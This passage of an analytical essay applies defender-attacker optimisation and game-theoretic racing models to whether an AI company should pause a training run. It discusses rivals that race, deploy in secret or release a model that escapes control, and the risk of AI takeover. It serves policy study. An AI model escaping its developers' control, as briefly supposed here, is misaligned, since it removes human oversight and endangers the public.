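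The best defence covered only two of the four lines in the original worst attack. The attacker could still have cut the other two, but did more damage elsewhere. The researchers then tried a natural rule of thumb: protect all four of those lines first, then use the remaining four protections as well as possible. The attacker switched to a different set of lines and caused $538,192 of damage an hour, almost 28 percent more than under the best defence.

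The rule of thumb achieved about three-quarters of the possible saving, so it is a reasonable choice for a planner without a computer. The researchers expected a larger gap in practice, because in their comparison the computer chose the last four lines perfectly and a real planner would not. They also simplified the grid by allowing attacks only on lines and giving every line the same repair time. In 2006 they could not solve the three-level model for a full-sized grid.

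A planner can also steer an opponent who adapts. Helfrich and Grass (2026), in *A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks*, applied the three-level model to data on German hospitals. The planner could strengthen computer systems, pay for spare capacity, or arrange for hospitals to take each other's patients. Their results favoured strengthening computer systems evenly across all hospitals, which pushed the attacker from rural areas towards cities. Cities could absorb an attack better because other hospitals were a short journey away. Company A could use the same idea during its three-month delay. If it can survive losing some customers but not its best engineers, it should secure the engineers first, so that courting customers becomes Company B's most damaging remaining option.

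The grid results are also evidence against ranked lists of priorities. Armies commonly rank the assets they want to defend and fund them in order until the money runs out. This assumes that the best plan for defending three assets is the best plan for defending two, plus one more asset. Brown and colleagues give the counterexample of a community that stretches 12 miles along one road and is buying bomb-disposal trucks. The best place for a single truck is at mile 6, where the longest drive is 6 miles. The best places for two trucks are at miles 3 and 9, which cut the longest drive to 3 miles. If the community keeps its first truck at mile 6 and adds another, then wherever the new truck goes, one end of the road will still be 6 miles from help.

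The same thing could happen to Company A. If it can afford only one measure to protect its delay, it might cut its prices, which would help a little with both customers and investors. If it can afford two, it might do better to sign long contracts with its customers and raise more capital instead of cutting prices. A committee that had ranked the measures one by one would keep the price cut because it ranked first.

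Planners can use the approach without solving all three levels. For the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which stores crude oil for emergencies, the researchers drew up three options by hand and searched only for the worst attack on each, measuring the damage in lost output. With no protection, the attacker could stop all output by destroying two components. When the planner protected a connected core of the system, the attacker had to destroy at least seven other components to push output below half. Guarding a wide zone around each storage site preserved three-quarters of the capacity, regardless of the number of attacks. This method finds the best plan only if it is among the options, but Company A could apply it in an afternoon by writing down three designs for its delay and looking for B's most damaging reply to each.

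### An attacker who knows everything

These models assume that the attacker understands the system perfectly and sees all its defences. Brown and colleagues call this assumption strong but prudent, because an attacker who knows less can do no more harm than one who knows everything. They also had evidence that attackers can learn a great deal from public sources. A captured al-Qaeda manual taught that such sources supply at least 80 percent of the information needed about an enemy. Teams of military students at the school who gathered public data on real systems often found everything they would have needed to plan a devastating attack.

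The researchers also planned for what an opponent could do rather than what it intended to do, because civilian planners, unlike military ones, have little experience judging which attack an enemy will choose. *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses* (2005), by Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, had given the same reason. AI companies are more like the civilian planners, since they have seen only a few rivals respond to only a few pauses.

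The argument from prudence shows that a chosen plan will do no worse than its calculated worst result, but not that it is the best plan to choose. Suppose one plan loses 50 to a fully informed attacker and 45 to a poorly informed one, while another loses 60 and 10. A worst-case planner takes the first plan, which loses 10 less against the informed attacker but 35 more against the poorly informed one. On average, the first plan is better only if the chance of facing the informed attacker is above about 78 percent.

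The guarantee also holds only if the attacker is no stronger than the planner assumed. If the planner expects four cut lines and the attacker can cut six, the outcome can be worse than the calculated worst case. Brown and colleagues therefore advise solving the model for a range of attacker strengths.

Their border example shows that the assumption also leaves out the benefit of hiding some defences. They modelled the area around Yuma, Arizona, as a network of routes. An infiltrator knows the chance of detection on each route and takes the safest. Without new measures, the chance of catching him was 0.04. Patrols, sensors and a checkpoint, all visible to him, raised it to only 0.07, and a second checkpoint raised it to 0.11. He could still pick the route they covered least. The researchers then placed a hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks on the route he believed to be safest,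 and the chance rose to 0.6.

The hidden measures used different equipment from the visible ones, so secrecy may not account for the whole increase. The researchers trusted the comparison between scenarios more than the absolute figures. They expected infiltrators to learn of the hidden measures eventually, because many people make the crossing. Still, a model in which the attacker sees everything can never show a benefit from hiding anything, because it leaves out surprise. Company A could quietly raise the pay of its key engineers and let B's recruiters waste their time, but this would work only until B received the first few refusals.

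### Supplying an army under attack

Military planners call the job of moving supplies while an enemy tries to stop them *contested logistics*. Recent studies of it differ mainly in how much freedom they give the enemy. *Contested logistics* (Chung, Sardak and colleagues, 2025) gives it very little. In this simulation of US military highways and railways, the enemy follows a fixed rule, first removing the links that lie on the largest number of shortest routes. When the enemy removed a tenth of the highway network by length, the network kept 70 percent of its function, compared with an average of 65 percent when a tenth was removed at random. Since the rule did less damage than chance, it did not find the worst attack, and a network that survives it may not survive a cleverer enemy. The rule became clearly more damaging than chance only when the enemy removed more than about 15 percent of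 the network.

Černý, Iyengar and Kroer (2025), in *Contested Route Planning*, modelled a much more capable enemy. They worked with the US Office of Naval Research on a tool for choosing a vehicle's route across a real road network. The enemy, called Red, has limited resources for attacking stretches of road, and some stretches take more resources to attack than others. Red chooses the attacks that will do the most harm given how the planner picks routes, rather than following a fixed rule. Unlike the attacker in the three-level model, Red has to commit its forces before it knows which route the vehicle will take. The planner can therefore pick at random from several routes, with the odds set to minimise the harm Red can expect to do, as Haywood's commander could mix two plans.

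With Red's budget at the highest level tested, a vehicle that chose its route at random had about a 70 percent chance of getting through on one Southern California journey. Its chance was 3 percent if it always took the fastest route and 10 percent if it always took a single route chosen to avoid the most dangerous roads. In a scenario based on the front in eastern Ukraine, random choice gave just over 70 percent, the fastest route 8 percent and the route avoiding dangerous roads 20 percent. A longer Californian journey had bottlenecks that every route had to use, and random choice gave only 29 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for the fastest route. The fixed routes did so badly partly because Red knew them in advance.

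The study also tested what happens when the planner misjudges Red's strength. In the Ukrainian scenario, a planner who prepared for the weakest Red but met the strongest got 42 percent of vehicles through, compared with 71 percent for one who had judged Red correctly. A planner who prepared for the strongest Red but met one with half that budget got 74 percent through instead of 89. In this comparison, overestimating Red lowered the share of vehicles getting through by 15 percentage points, about half the drop from underestimating it.

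A model can also vary how much the enemy sees. In *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated placing 20 military assets, such as aircraft and fuel depots, among a handful of bases. The enemy observes the placement with some probability and then shifts its attack towards what it has seen. In one case, designed to mislead, the most valuable base looked safe 95 percent of the time. A planner who ignored the enemy's response put everything there, and the plan's efficiency fell by 64 percent as the probability of observation rose from zero to one. A planner who revised the placement after each predicted response lost less than 8 percent.

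In two other cases, though, when the enemy saw everything, the revising planner did less than half as well as the one who ignored the enemy. The revising planner responded only to the latest predicted reply, like the planner who protects each town in turn, and in one of those cases moved assets towards the base under threat. A simpler method, which ranked each base by its worst scenario, scored best in both regions the researchers later compared. Its lead over planning for the average threat was small (0.338 against 0.324 in the Indo-Pacific), and the comparison used deliberately hostile scenarios, which favour a worst-case method.

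In some exercises, people play the enemy instead of a formula. In August 2025, 28 leaders of the US Defense Logistics Agency played both the Chinese and the American side in a three-day game about a war over Taiwan (Rhem, *Wargaming the future to sharpen readiness*, 2025). One participant observed that decisions repeatedly took longer than supplies did. The three-level formula leaves out this delay because its operator always finds the best response at once. Company A's board might need three weeks to respond if B tried to win over its customers, and many of them could have signed with B by then.

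Human players can still miss moves. Welch (2026) drew on more than a hundred logistics games and exercises in *Wargames Keep Warning Us About Congested Logistics*, written for the Modern War Institute. She found that they often failed to reflect how a rival would go after civilian transport and industry as well as military targets.

### When the worst reply is not the one a rival wants

Company A can learn from these planners to judge a plan only after working out B's best reply to it. If A strengthens whatever B attacked last time, B may just attack something else.

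But the models assume that the attacker wants whatever hurts the defender most, which is wrong for companies in an assurance game. Alderson and colleagues deliberately chose this assumption over a more general model in which the attacker has its own aims, because they would have had to guess a terrorist's true aims from expert opinions that nobody could check. Helfrich and Grass defend the same assumption as a way of studying the worst case. Brown and colleagues also modelled business competitors and dissatisfied labour unions as attackers. But a union that closes a port wants a better contract and will go back to work when it gets one. B courts A's customers to make money and will stop when winning another customer costs more than the customer is worth.

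B's most damaging reply might be to drop its safety tests and release a model that escapes control. That would hurt B as well, so B may much prefer to try to win A's customers. To allow for this, A has to change the middle of the formula so that B picks the reply best for itself, as in the leader-follower games.

The change can reverse A's choice. Suppose A can take only one precaution. It can either sign long contracts with its customers or give B its best safety tests and the staff to run them, which would make even a hurried release less dangerous. The numbers measure the harm to A.

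| | B courts A's customers | B drops its own safety tests | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A signs long contracts** | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| **A shares its tests** | 4 | 6 | 6 |

A worst-case planner shares the tests, because the most A can lose is then 6, compared with 10 if it signs the contracts. If A is sure that B fears an accident and will only court customers, A should sign the contracts, because it loses 1 instead of 4. If A isn't sure, let *r* be the chance that B drops its tests. A's average loss is 4 + 2*r* if it shares and 1 + 9*r* if it signs, so sharing is better when *r* is above 3/7 (about 43 percent).

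This threshold depends heavily on how bad the accident would be. If the harm in the right-hand column were ten times as great, at 100 and 60, sharing would be better whenever *r* exceeded 7 percent. A would then need to be very confident about B's fears before it could safely ignore the worst reply.

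## Predicting the response from payoffs: models of racing and pausing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the first formal models of an AI race. Each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and the fastest team builds the first powerful AI. Later modellers have mostly changed what the teams can choose, what they know and what the loser gets.

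Teams in this model choose only once, so it can't predict how a rival would respond to a pause. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh instead model two firms that can change speed at any moment.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (paused) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that races for two units of time gains two units of capability. Safety research advances on its own at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research can support. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and its *hazard* (the chance per unit of time) stays the same or rises as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

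If the leading firm is above the threshold when it pauses, the hazard continues until safety research catches up, because a pause doesn't make existing models safe.

A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally. Each firm maximizes its total profit over time, discounting later profit at rate *r*, and cares about a disaster only because its profits would stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to others would find restraint easier.

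The analysis compares two ways the firms can behave. In the first, both always race. In the second, called *pacing*, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, the leader picks the best moment to wait for it, and once they are level they advance together at the speed of safety research. Pacing still allows progress, at speed *g* instead of 1.

The hazard changes during a race, so the two economists reduce it to a single number, the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the safety threshold worth as much as it is under the changing hazard. If *R* is the value of racing forever from that point, per unit of starting profit, the effective hazard is 1/*R* − (*r* − α + β).

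The firms' choices then depend on two cutoffs. Firms advance 1 − *g* faster when they race together than when they pace together, and each unit of joint progress raises profit at rate α − β. Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to profit growth. If the effective hazard is smaller than this, the extra growth outweighs the danger and pacing can't last.

The higher cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever the firm does. By slowing to the safe speed, the firm gives up (1 − *g*)α of its own growth, and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. If the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, a leader gains by slowing for a while even against such a rival, so permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

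| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes | With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the ratios between these rates matter. The paper's example uses a discount rate of 3 per unit. If that corresponds to a firm discounting future profit at 30 percent a year, one unit is ten years, and the cutoffs are hazard rates of 5 and 10 percent a year.

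### Why the same slowdown can fail or succeed

In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9, a level at which both outcomes are stable. The leader starts exactly on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.2, and its rival has 0.1.

Suppose the rival always races. If the leader races too, it keeps its lead and gets 0.3448 for each unit of its starting profit. (This is the *R* in the formula, since 1/0.3448 − 2 = 0.9.) If the leader slows to the safe speed, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's profit stays constant until then, because the gain from its own progress (2 × 1/2) cancels the loss from its rival's (1 × 1). That safe interval is worth 0.1504. The leader then has to race without a lead, which is worth 0.1892 after discounting. The total is 0.3396, slightly less than 0.3448, so the leader won't slow down.

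If the rival will slow down once it has caught up, the first part is still worth 0.1504. But pacing forever is worth 0.4, compared with 0.3448 for racing, and adds 0.2195 after discounting. The total is now about 0.37, so slowing down is clearly better than racing.

So the leader gains 0.025 if the rival matches its slowdown and loses 0.005 if the rival doesn't, which makes slowing down worthwhile if the chance of a match is above about 17 percent. The loss is small because the leader can start racing again as soon as it sees that its rival has not slowed. Fudenberg and Koh chose the numbers to illustrate the middle region, so the 17 percent threshold shouldn't be applied to real companies.

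Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. With a constant hazard of 0.4, the same profit rates and *g* at one half, the firms can only race, because the hazard is below the lower cutoff of 0.5. Raising *g* to three quarters lowers the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, which makes pacing possible. Patience also helps if the hazard rises during a race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years. Company A is delaying its training run partly to do more safety research, but these calculations omit that benefit because firms in the model can't speed up the research themselves.

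A leader can also wait too long to pause. If safety research is already far behind, the pause would have to be long, and the leader would face the hazard throughout. It then prefers to keep racing, even if its rival would have matched the pause.

### Racing in secret

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see the other's speed. But AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore adds a detection lag *L* between a model's development and its release. It assumes that the rival first sees the model at release, which is also when the model starts to earn money and create risk.

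A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Its rival can race too once it finds out, but both firms have the same top speed, so the lead is permanent. A longer lag makes the lead bigger, and beyond some length of lag, the lead is worth more than continued pacing. Each firm can work this out about the other, so the arrangement fails even if both would have preferred it.

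The longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the danger. With the example's profit and discount rates, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 0.61 units of time for a constant hazard of 0.9, but only about 0.09 for a hazard of 0.6. If a unit is ten years, the limit is roughly six years at the higher hazard and ten months at the lower. If profits, discounting and danger all ran ten times as fast, the limits would be about seven months and one month.

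The lag makes no difference outside the middle region. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even if the firms see everything immediately. Above the upper cutoff, pacing works however long the lag is, because a firm would keep to the safe speed even without a threat from its rival.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator inside each company to report on unreleased models, and name METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Company A has particular reason to want this because, if B's models take six months to reach the public, A would not otherwise find out that B had raced until A's own three-month delay was over.

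### Races between states

Abraham and colleagues at RAND model two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the thinking in economic and military work. Each country chooses between a baseline programme and an accelerated one, which puts less into reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets a smaller payoff, *B*. A country that stays with the baseline while the other accelerates builds AGI first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*.

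Accelerating alone raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting the cost *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 60, or 12. If *c* is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a rival will accelerate when the other country pauses. If *c* is 15, they are in an assurance game, and a rival will pause if it believes the other country will too. Once one country accelerates, both incur all of *c*, so the other gains no safety by pausing.

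In a second version, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives and earn ordinary returns from AI while they wait. As in the graph model, restraint can last even in a prisoner's dilemma if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. Restraint also requires that the countries expect many more rounds, and that they earn more in the meantime when both hold back than when both accelerate. It therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. The earnings condition is also hard to meet, since faster development usually gives companies better products to sell. Fudenberg and Koh assume the opposite, that two firms that advance together earn more than two that stand still.

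*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, is more pessimistic about the United States and China. In its first game, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant strategy for both countries. A state that paused would therefore face sabotage anyway. In Root's analysis, repeated play, AGI-based "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike all add to the instability. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems.

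Roussel and colleagues, unlike either RAND paper, build their main argument on one side being ahead. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once whether to race or pause on the way to superintelligence. A state that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses has no chance of causing one but moves more slowly. It can still finish first, so "pausing" here is closer to careful development than to a full stop.

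Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Suppose the loser of a safe race gets nothing and *C* is 2, meaning a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. With the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, its formulas give three predictions, depending on the lead.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Prediction |
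|---|---|
| 50 percent | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
| 73 percent | Both race |
| 88 percent | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races |

If a frontrunner with a moderate lead pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 27 to 62 percent by racing. That would hurt the frontrunner too much, so it races too. If the lead is large, racing raises the laggard's chance only from 12 to 38 percent. The laggard still races, but the frontrunner now does better to pause and remain the likely winner than to race and add its own 15 percent risk. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion". A frontrunner in this position should pause even though it should expect the laggard to keep racing. If *C* were 4 instead of 2, the laggard would pause as well.

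*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first posted in December 2025) makes the bleakest prediction. In its model, two states each decide whether to deploy AGI before the other. The leader pays a cost *I*. With probability π, the AGI is safe and the leader gains its value, *V*. Otherwise, there is a disaster and the states each lose *D*.

Suppose *I* is 10, π is 0.8, *V* is 20 and *D* is 100, and the follower gets no share of the prize. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14. Letting the rival deploy is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20, because the follower suffers the disaster too. The state therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss. If the disaster were ten times worse, the values would be −194 and −200, and the state would still be better off by 6 if it went first, because the expected loss from disaster is the same whichever side deploys.

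Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". In the example, a state deploys once *V* exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. If *D* is 1,000, the second threshold rises to 262.5 and the first does not change. Tan concludes that voluntary pauses will probably fail, and that even a serious accident would not stop the race.

*D* cancels when the state compares deploying with letting a rival deploy at the same moment with the same risk. Deploying is better in that comparison, but if neither deployed, each would get 0 instead of −14. Safety also improves with research time in Tan's model, so a rival that deployed a year later would bring a smaller risk, and *D* would no longer cancel. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues model countries before a race begins, whereas Tan's own model describes a race already under way, in which the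 rival accelerates by default. That may be true of some races, but a model that assumes the rival will deploy regardless isn't evidence that the rival would ignore a pause.

The disaster affects the decision again when a state thinks its own methods are safer than its rival's. If it gives itself an 80 percent chance of deploying safely and its rival 70 percent, going first reduces the expected loss from disaster by a tenth of *D*, or 10 in the example. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state would deploy AGI of any positive value. If every party trusts its own methods most, those that fear a disaster most have the strongest reason to hurry.

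### Whether the laggard should stop first

Most discussion of pauses concerns the leader. The forum essay *pause from behind losing heroically* argues that the laggard should stop first if it is certain to lose anyway. The leader would then have no competitor to stay ahead of, so it could pause too, take time to be careful, and win later with less risk of losing control of its AI.

For both sides to pause, four conditions must hold for the laggard: it can't catch up at present speeds; the leader won't slow down on its own for long enough to be overtaken; the laggard would rather live in a world run by the leader than see an AI take over; and there is no useful prize for coming second, because whoever crosses some threshold first controls the world. The leader must be able to tell if the laggard restarts, and must be sure of staying ahead if both restart, even after an unexpected technical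 breakthrough.

If all this holds, the laggard has reason to stop even if it thinks the leader probably won't pause. Suppose a pause by the leader would cut the risk of an AI takeover by 10 percentage points, and the laggard's stopping has a 20 percent chance of leading to that pause. By stopping, the laggard cuts its own risk by 2 points and gives up nothing, since it would not have won anyway.

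The argument is fragile because it depends on the laggard having zero chance of winning. In the Subversion case, the laggard begins with a 12 percent chance and races to raise it to 38 percent. Few companies would accept that they had no chance, and even fewer could tell their investors that. The essay's author mostly abandoned the argument in May 2026, saying that AI progress may be too uneven for it to hold and that a short pause would probably not be enough to make AI safe.

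Fudenberg and Koh predict the reverse order, with the leader holding back while the laggard races to catch up. The laggard's racing does no harm in their model, because only the more capable firm's position creates danger. It also shortens the leader's wait; if the laggard moved slowly, the leader would find waiting less attractive and might race instead. If Company B races during A's delay, it could be taking the first step toward pacing together or simply trying to win, and A can't tell which until B catches up.

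### Where the predictions part

The models give such different answers because they make different assumptions about the same few things.

| | Effect of one side's pause on the danger | What the loser gets | Can a paused side restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Lower while the pausing side leads | A reduced profit | At any time |
| Abraham and colleagues | None if the other side accelerates | A fixed payoff | Only in the repeated version |
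| Roussel and colleagues | Lower if the pausing side might win | Anything from nothing to the full prize | No |
| Tan | None, because the rival deploys instead | Close to nothing | Until someone deploys |

In all four, both sides suffer if the disaster happens. The four differ in whether one side can make it less likely by acting alone. Whether a company can do so depends on its lead. If B could release an equally dangerous model a week after A would have released its own, A's delay adds almost no safety and Tan's comparison is about right. If B needs another year, A's delay allows an extra year of safety research.

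A regulator could also make the deploying side bear more of the loss from a disaster than its rival. Tan proposes that the deploying side post a sum beforehand and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The sum would have to be 2*D*, or 200 in the example, to make that side as cautious as a planner who counted both states' losses. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the loss from a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still raise the value at which deployment becomes tempting.

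The evidence on the size of the danger is thin. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. These are opinions about AI in general, but the model needs an estimate of the extra risk from racing, which is harder to ask about.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also quantifies the lead. In its main case, the follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month, and a leader that pauses alone has 12 months before the follower overtakes it. The chance of a global catastrophe is 29 percent with the best-timed unilateral pause and 6.7 percent if both sides pause for 24 months. These figures assume that the period of rapid AI progress would last 18 months at full speed. If it would last 36 months, the leader still has about 12 months,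 but the two probabilities rise to 49 and 26 percent. The model is therefore a better guide to how long the leader can pause than to how much a pause reduces the risk.

A pause is less risky to try if the leader can restart. In the worked example, the leader lost only 0.005 by slowing down against a rival that raced on. If it could never speed up again, its payoff would have been about 0.297 instead of 0.3396. It would then need to be about two-thirds sure that the rival would match its slowdown, instead of 17 percent sure, before slowing down. An irrevocable pause also removes the threat of restarting, which may be what deters the rival from racing. *Racing to Ruin*, a separate paper by Fudenberg and Koh, examines a race in which stopping is final.

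None of the modellers measures how quickly a real developer could restart, though Company A could find this out about itself. Its delay is easy to reverse if it keeps its computers and engineers, but much harder if it has rented out the computers and the engineers have left for B.

The size of the winner's prize may matter most, because a small prize makes restraint attractive in nearly every model. Armstrong and colleagues represent the prize with *enmity*, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In one case, two teams don't know anyone's ability, including their own, and ability can count for up to 1.5 times as much in the race as dropping every precaution. The chance of disaster is then 25 percent at an enmity of 1 but zero at 0.5, because at 0.5 neither team gains by cutting precautions.

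Giving the loser a share of the prize also encourages caution in the other models. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a joint pause between evenly matched states becomes stable when a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser kept 30 percent of the prize, that threshold would fall to about 0.8. In Tan's example, guaranteeing the follower 40 percent of the prize would delay deployment as much as the impossibly large deposit. A treaty or contract could guarantee such a share by dividing the profits from AGI, an arrangement known as a *windfall clause*.

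Nobody has measured this prize. Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing because AGI would give its owner decisive power over everyone else, while Abraham and colleagues accept that a country might even do better by coming second and learning from the first. Neither view has been tested, since AGI doesn't exist yet. The commercial part of the prize is easier to measure. Company A can look up how many customers it lost after each of B's past releases, which is close to what Fudenberg and Koh mean by β, though they don't estimate it themselves.

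Finally, the models seem to conflict on whether rivals should know more about each other. Openness helps in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* but does harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model. With the same two teams at an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 25 percent when nobody knows anyone's ability to 50 percent when each team knows its own, and to about 52 percent when each knows both teams' abilities. A team that learns its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

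The two results concern different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how able they are before making a single, final choice, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm sees how fast its rival is moving and can respond. Tan's discussion of inspections covers both effects. Early in a race, proof that a rival is years from deployment lets the leader take its time. Near the end, the same inspections would show a trailing developer that it was about to lose, and it might deploy an unsafe system immediately.

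The papers treat the detection lag as an unknown and don't measure it for any company. Even without those measurements, Company A can choose what to disclose. It wants B to be sure that its training run has stopped, but has less reason to let B know how strong its unreleased models are. Inspectors could confirm that A's computers are idle without revealing its test scores.

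## Allowing for opponents who reason differently or know less

The racing models use an equilibrium to predict a rival's move, so the prediction is right only if the rival reaches the same equilibrium. To do that, Company B must know the payoffs on both sides, know that Company A knows them too, and calculate without mistakes. In practice, B's board may misjudge A's finances and have only twenty minutes to discuss A's announcement.

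Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, list the usual objections to predicting real decisions with game theory. Common knowledge is rare. In a three-way auction, for example, two bidders can have different ideas of what the third would pay, and neither will reveal theirs. Behavioural economists have repeatedly found that people don't make the moves game theory prescribes. A game may also have several equilibria, and if A plays its part in one while B plays its part in another, A could end up pausing alone. Finally, a small error in the analyst's guess about the opponent's payoffs can change the answer a lot, and an opponent with something to hide won't correct it.

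Banks and colleagues also object that game theory produces pessimistic and expensive plans because it assumes an opponent who does as much damage as possible. This objection applies to worst-case planning but not to game theory as a whole. In the assurance game, for example, B's best response to a pause is to pause as well. Banks and colleagues concede that none of the objections is decisive.

### Putting probabilities on the opponent

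In their alternative, *adversarial risk analysis*, the planner solves only its own decision problem instead of everyone's at once. It estimates probabilities for the opponent's moves and picks its own best move given those probabilities.

The method separates three kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty is about the outcome once both sides have acted. For example, A might delay and B might match the delay, but the extra safety research could still produce nothing useful. *Epistemic* uncertainty is about the opponent's values, beliefs and resources, such as how much B fears an accident and how much cash it has. *Concept* uncertainty is about how the opponent decides. B might calculate carefully, copy the market leader, or act on its founder's impulses.

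Since B sees A's delay before it replies, A should choose the move *d* that maximises

Σ*ₐ* Σ*ₛ* *u*(*d*, *a*, *s*) × *p*(*s* | *d*, *a*) × *p*(*a* | *d*)

Here *a* is B's reply and *s* is the outcome. The first factor is how much A values the result, the second is the chance of that outcome given both moves, and the third is the chance that B replies with *a* after seeing *d*. Analysts have well-tested ways to estimate the first two. The third is the hardest to estimate, and A does so by solving B's problem many times with different guesses about B.

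Suppose A thinks that B will pause if B's expected loss from an accident is greater than its commercial gain from continuing to race. A treats every gain between 0 and 10 as equally likely, and every expected loss between 0 and 8. A computer then draws a gain and a loss at random from these ranges 10,000 times. In a draw with a gain of 7 and a loss of 3, B races, while in one with a gain of 2 and a loss of 5, B pauses. B pauses in about 4,000 of the draws, so A estimates the probability of a pause at 40 percent.

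More draws would make the 40 percent estimate more stable but no more accurate. If A had assumed a largest possible loss of 4 instead of 8, the estimate would have been 20 percent.

### Level-k reasoning and a book auction

To simulate B's choice, A may also need to guess what B expects A to do. *Level-k reasoning* limits how many rounds of this guessing each player does. A level-0 player doesn't strategise, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, and a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1.

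Banks and colleagues illustrate this with two people, Daphne and Apollo, who submit sealed bids for a first edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Daphne, a level-2 bidder, assumes that Apollo is a level-1 bidder who thinks she will bid a random fraction of what the book is worth to her.

In the example, Apollo believes that a bid of *a* dollars will win with probability (*a*/200)⁹. If the book is worth *v* dollars to him, his expected profit is (*v* − *a*)(*a*/200)⁹. A higher bid is more likely to win but earns less if it does. His expected profit is highest when 9(*v* − *a*) = *a*, or *a* = 0.9*v*, so he bids 90 percent of what the book is worth to him.

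Daphne doesn't know that value, but she thinks it lies between $140 and $200, most likely about $170. She therefore expects a bid between $126 and $180, most likely about $153. The book is worth $175 to her. Banks and colleagues give her best bid as $161.67, but their own figures give about $156.22. With a bid of $156.22, she wins about 61 percent of the time and gains $18.78 when she does, for an average gain of $11.50. With a bid of $161.67, she would win 77 percent of the time, but her average gain would fall to $10.26.

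According to Banks and colleagues, experiments suggest that people rarely reason beyond level 2, so an analyst can usually stop there. The choice of level 0 can matter more than the number of levels. In the assurance game, suppose the companies choose without seeing each other's move, and a level-0 company keeps to its schedule out of habit. A level-1 company expects its rival to race, so it races too, as do all higher levels. If a level-0 company instead pauses seven times in ten, a level-1 company pauses, because that exceeds the threshold of one half, and all higher levels follow. In both cases, reasoning beyond level 1 doesn't change B's choice, which depends on what the companies expect from one that isn't thinking about its rivals.

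### An estimate for Company A

Company A can now estimate whether its three-month delay is worthwhile. The numbers in this example are invented. A thinks B could be one of three types: a commercial rival that mostly cares about revenue, a conditional cooperator that would like to slow down if others do, or a rival that never stops. A full analysis would simulate each type's reply, but this example assumes the chances.

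| Type of rival | A's probability | Matches the delay | Ignores it | Exploits it | Value of delaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commercial** | 50% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −2.4 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 30% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| **Never stops** | 20% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4.0 |
| **All types together** | 100% | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.33 | −0.20 |

The overall chance of a match is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.26. The same method gives 0.41 for the chance that the delay is ignored and 0.33 for the chance that it is exploited. A values a matched delay at 10, an ignored one at −2 and an exploited one at −6, so the expected value of delaying is 0.26 × 10 − 0.41 × 2 − 0.33 × 6 = −0.20. Keeping to schedule is worth 0, so A should not delay.

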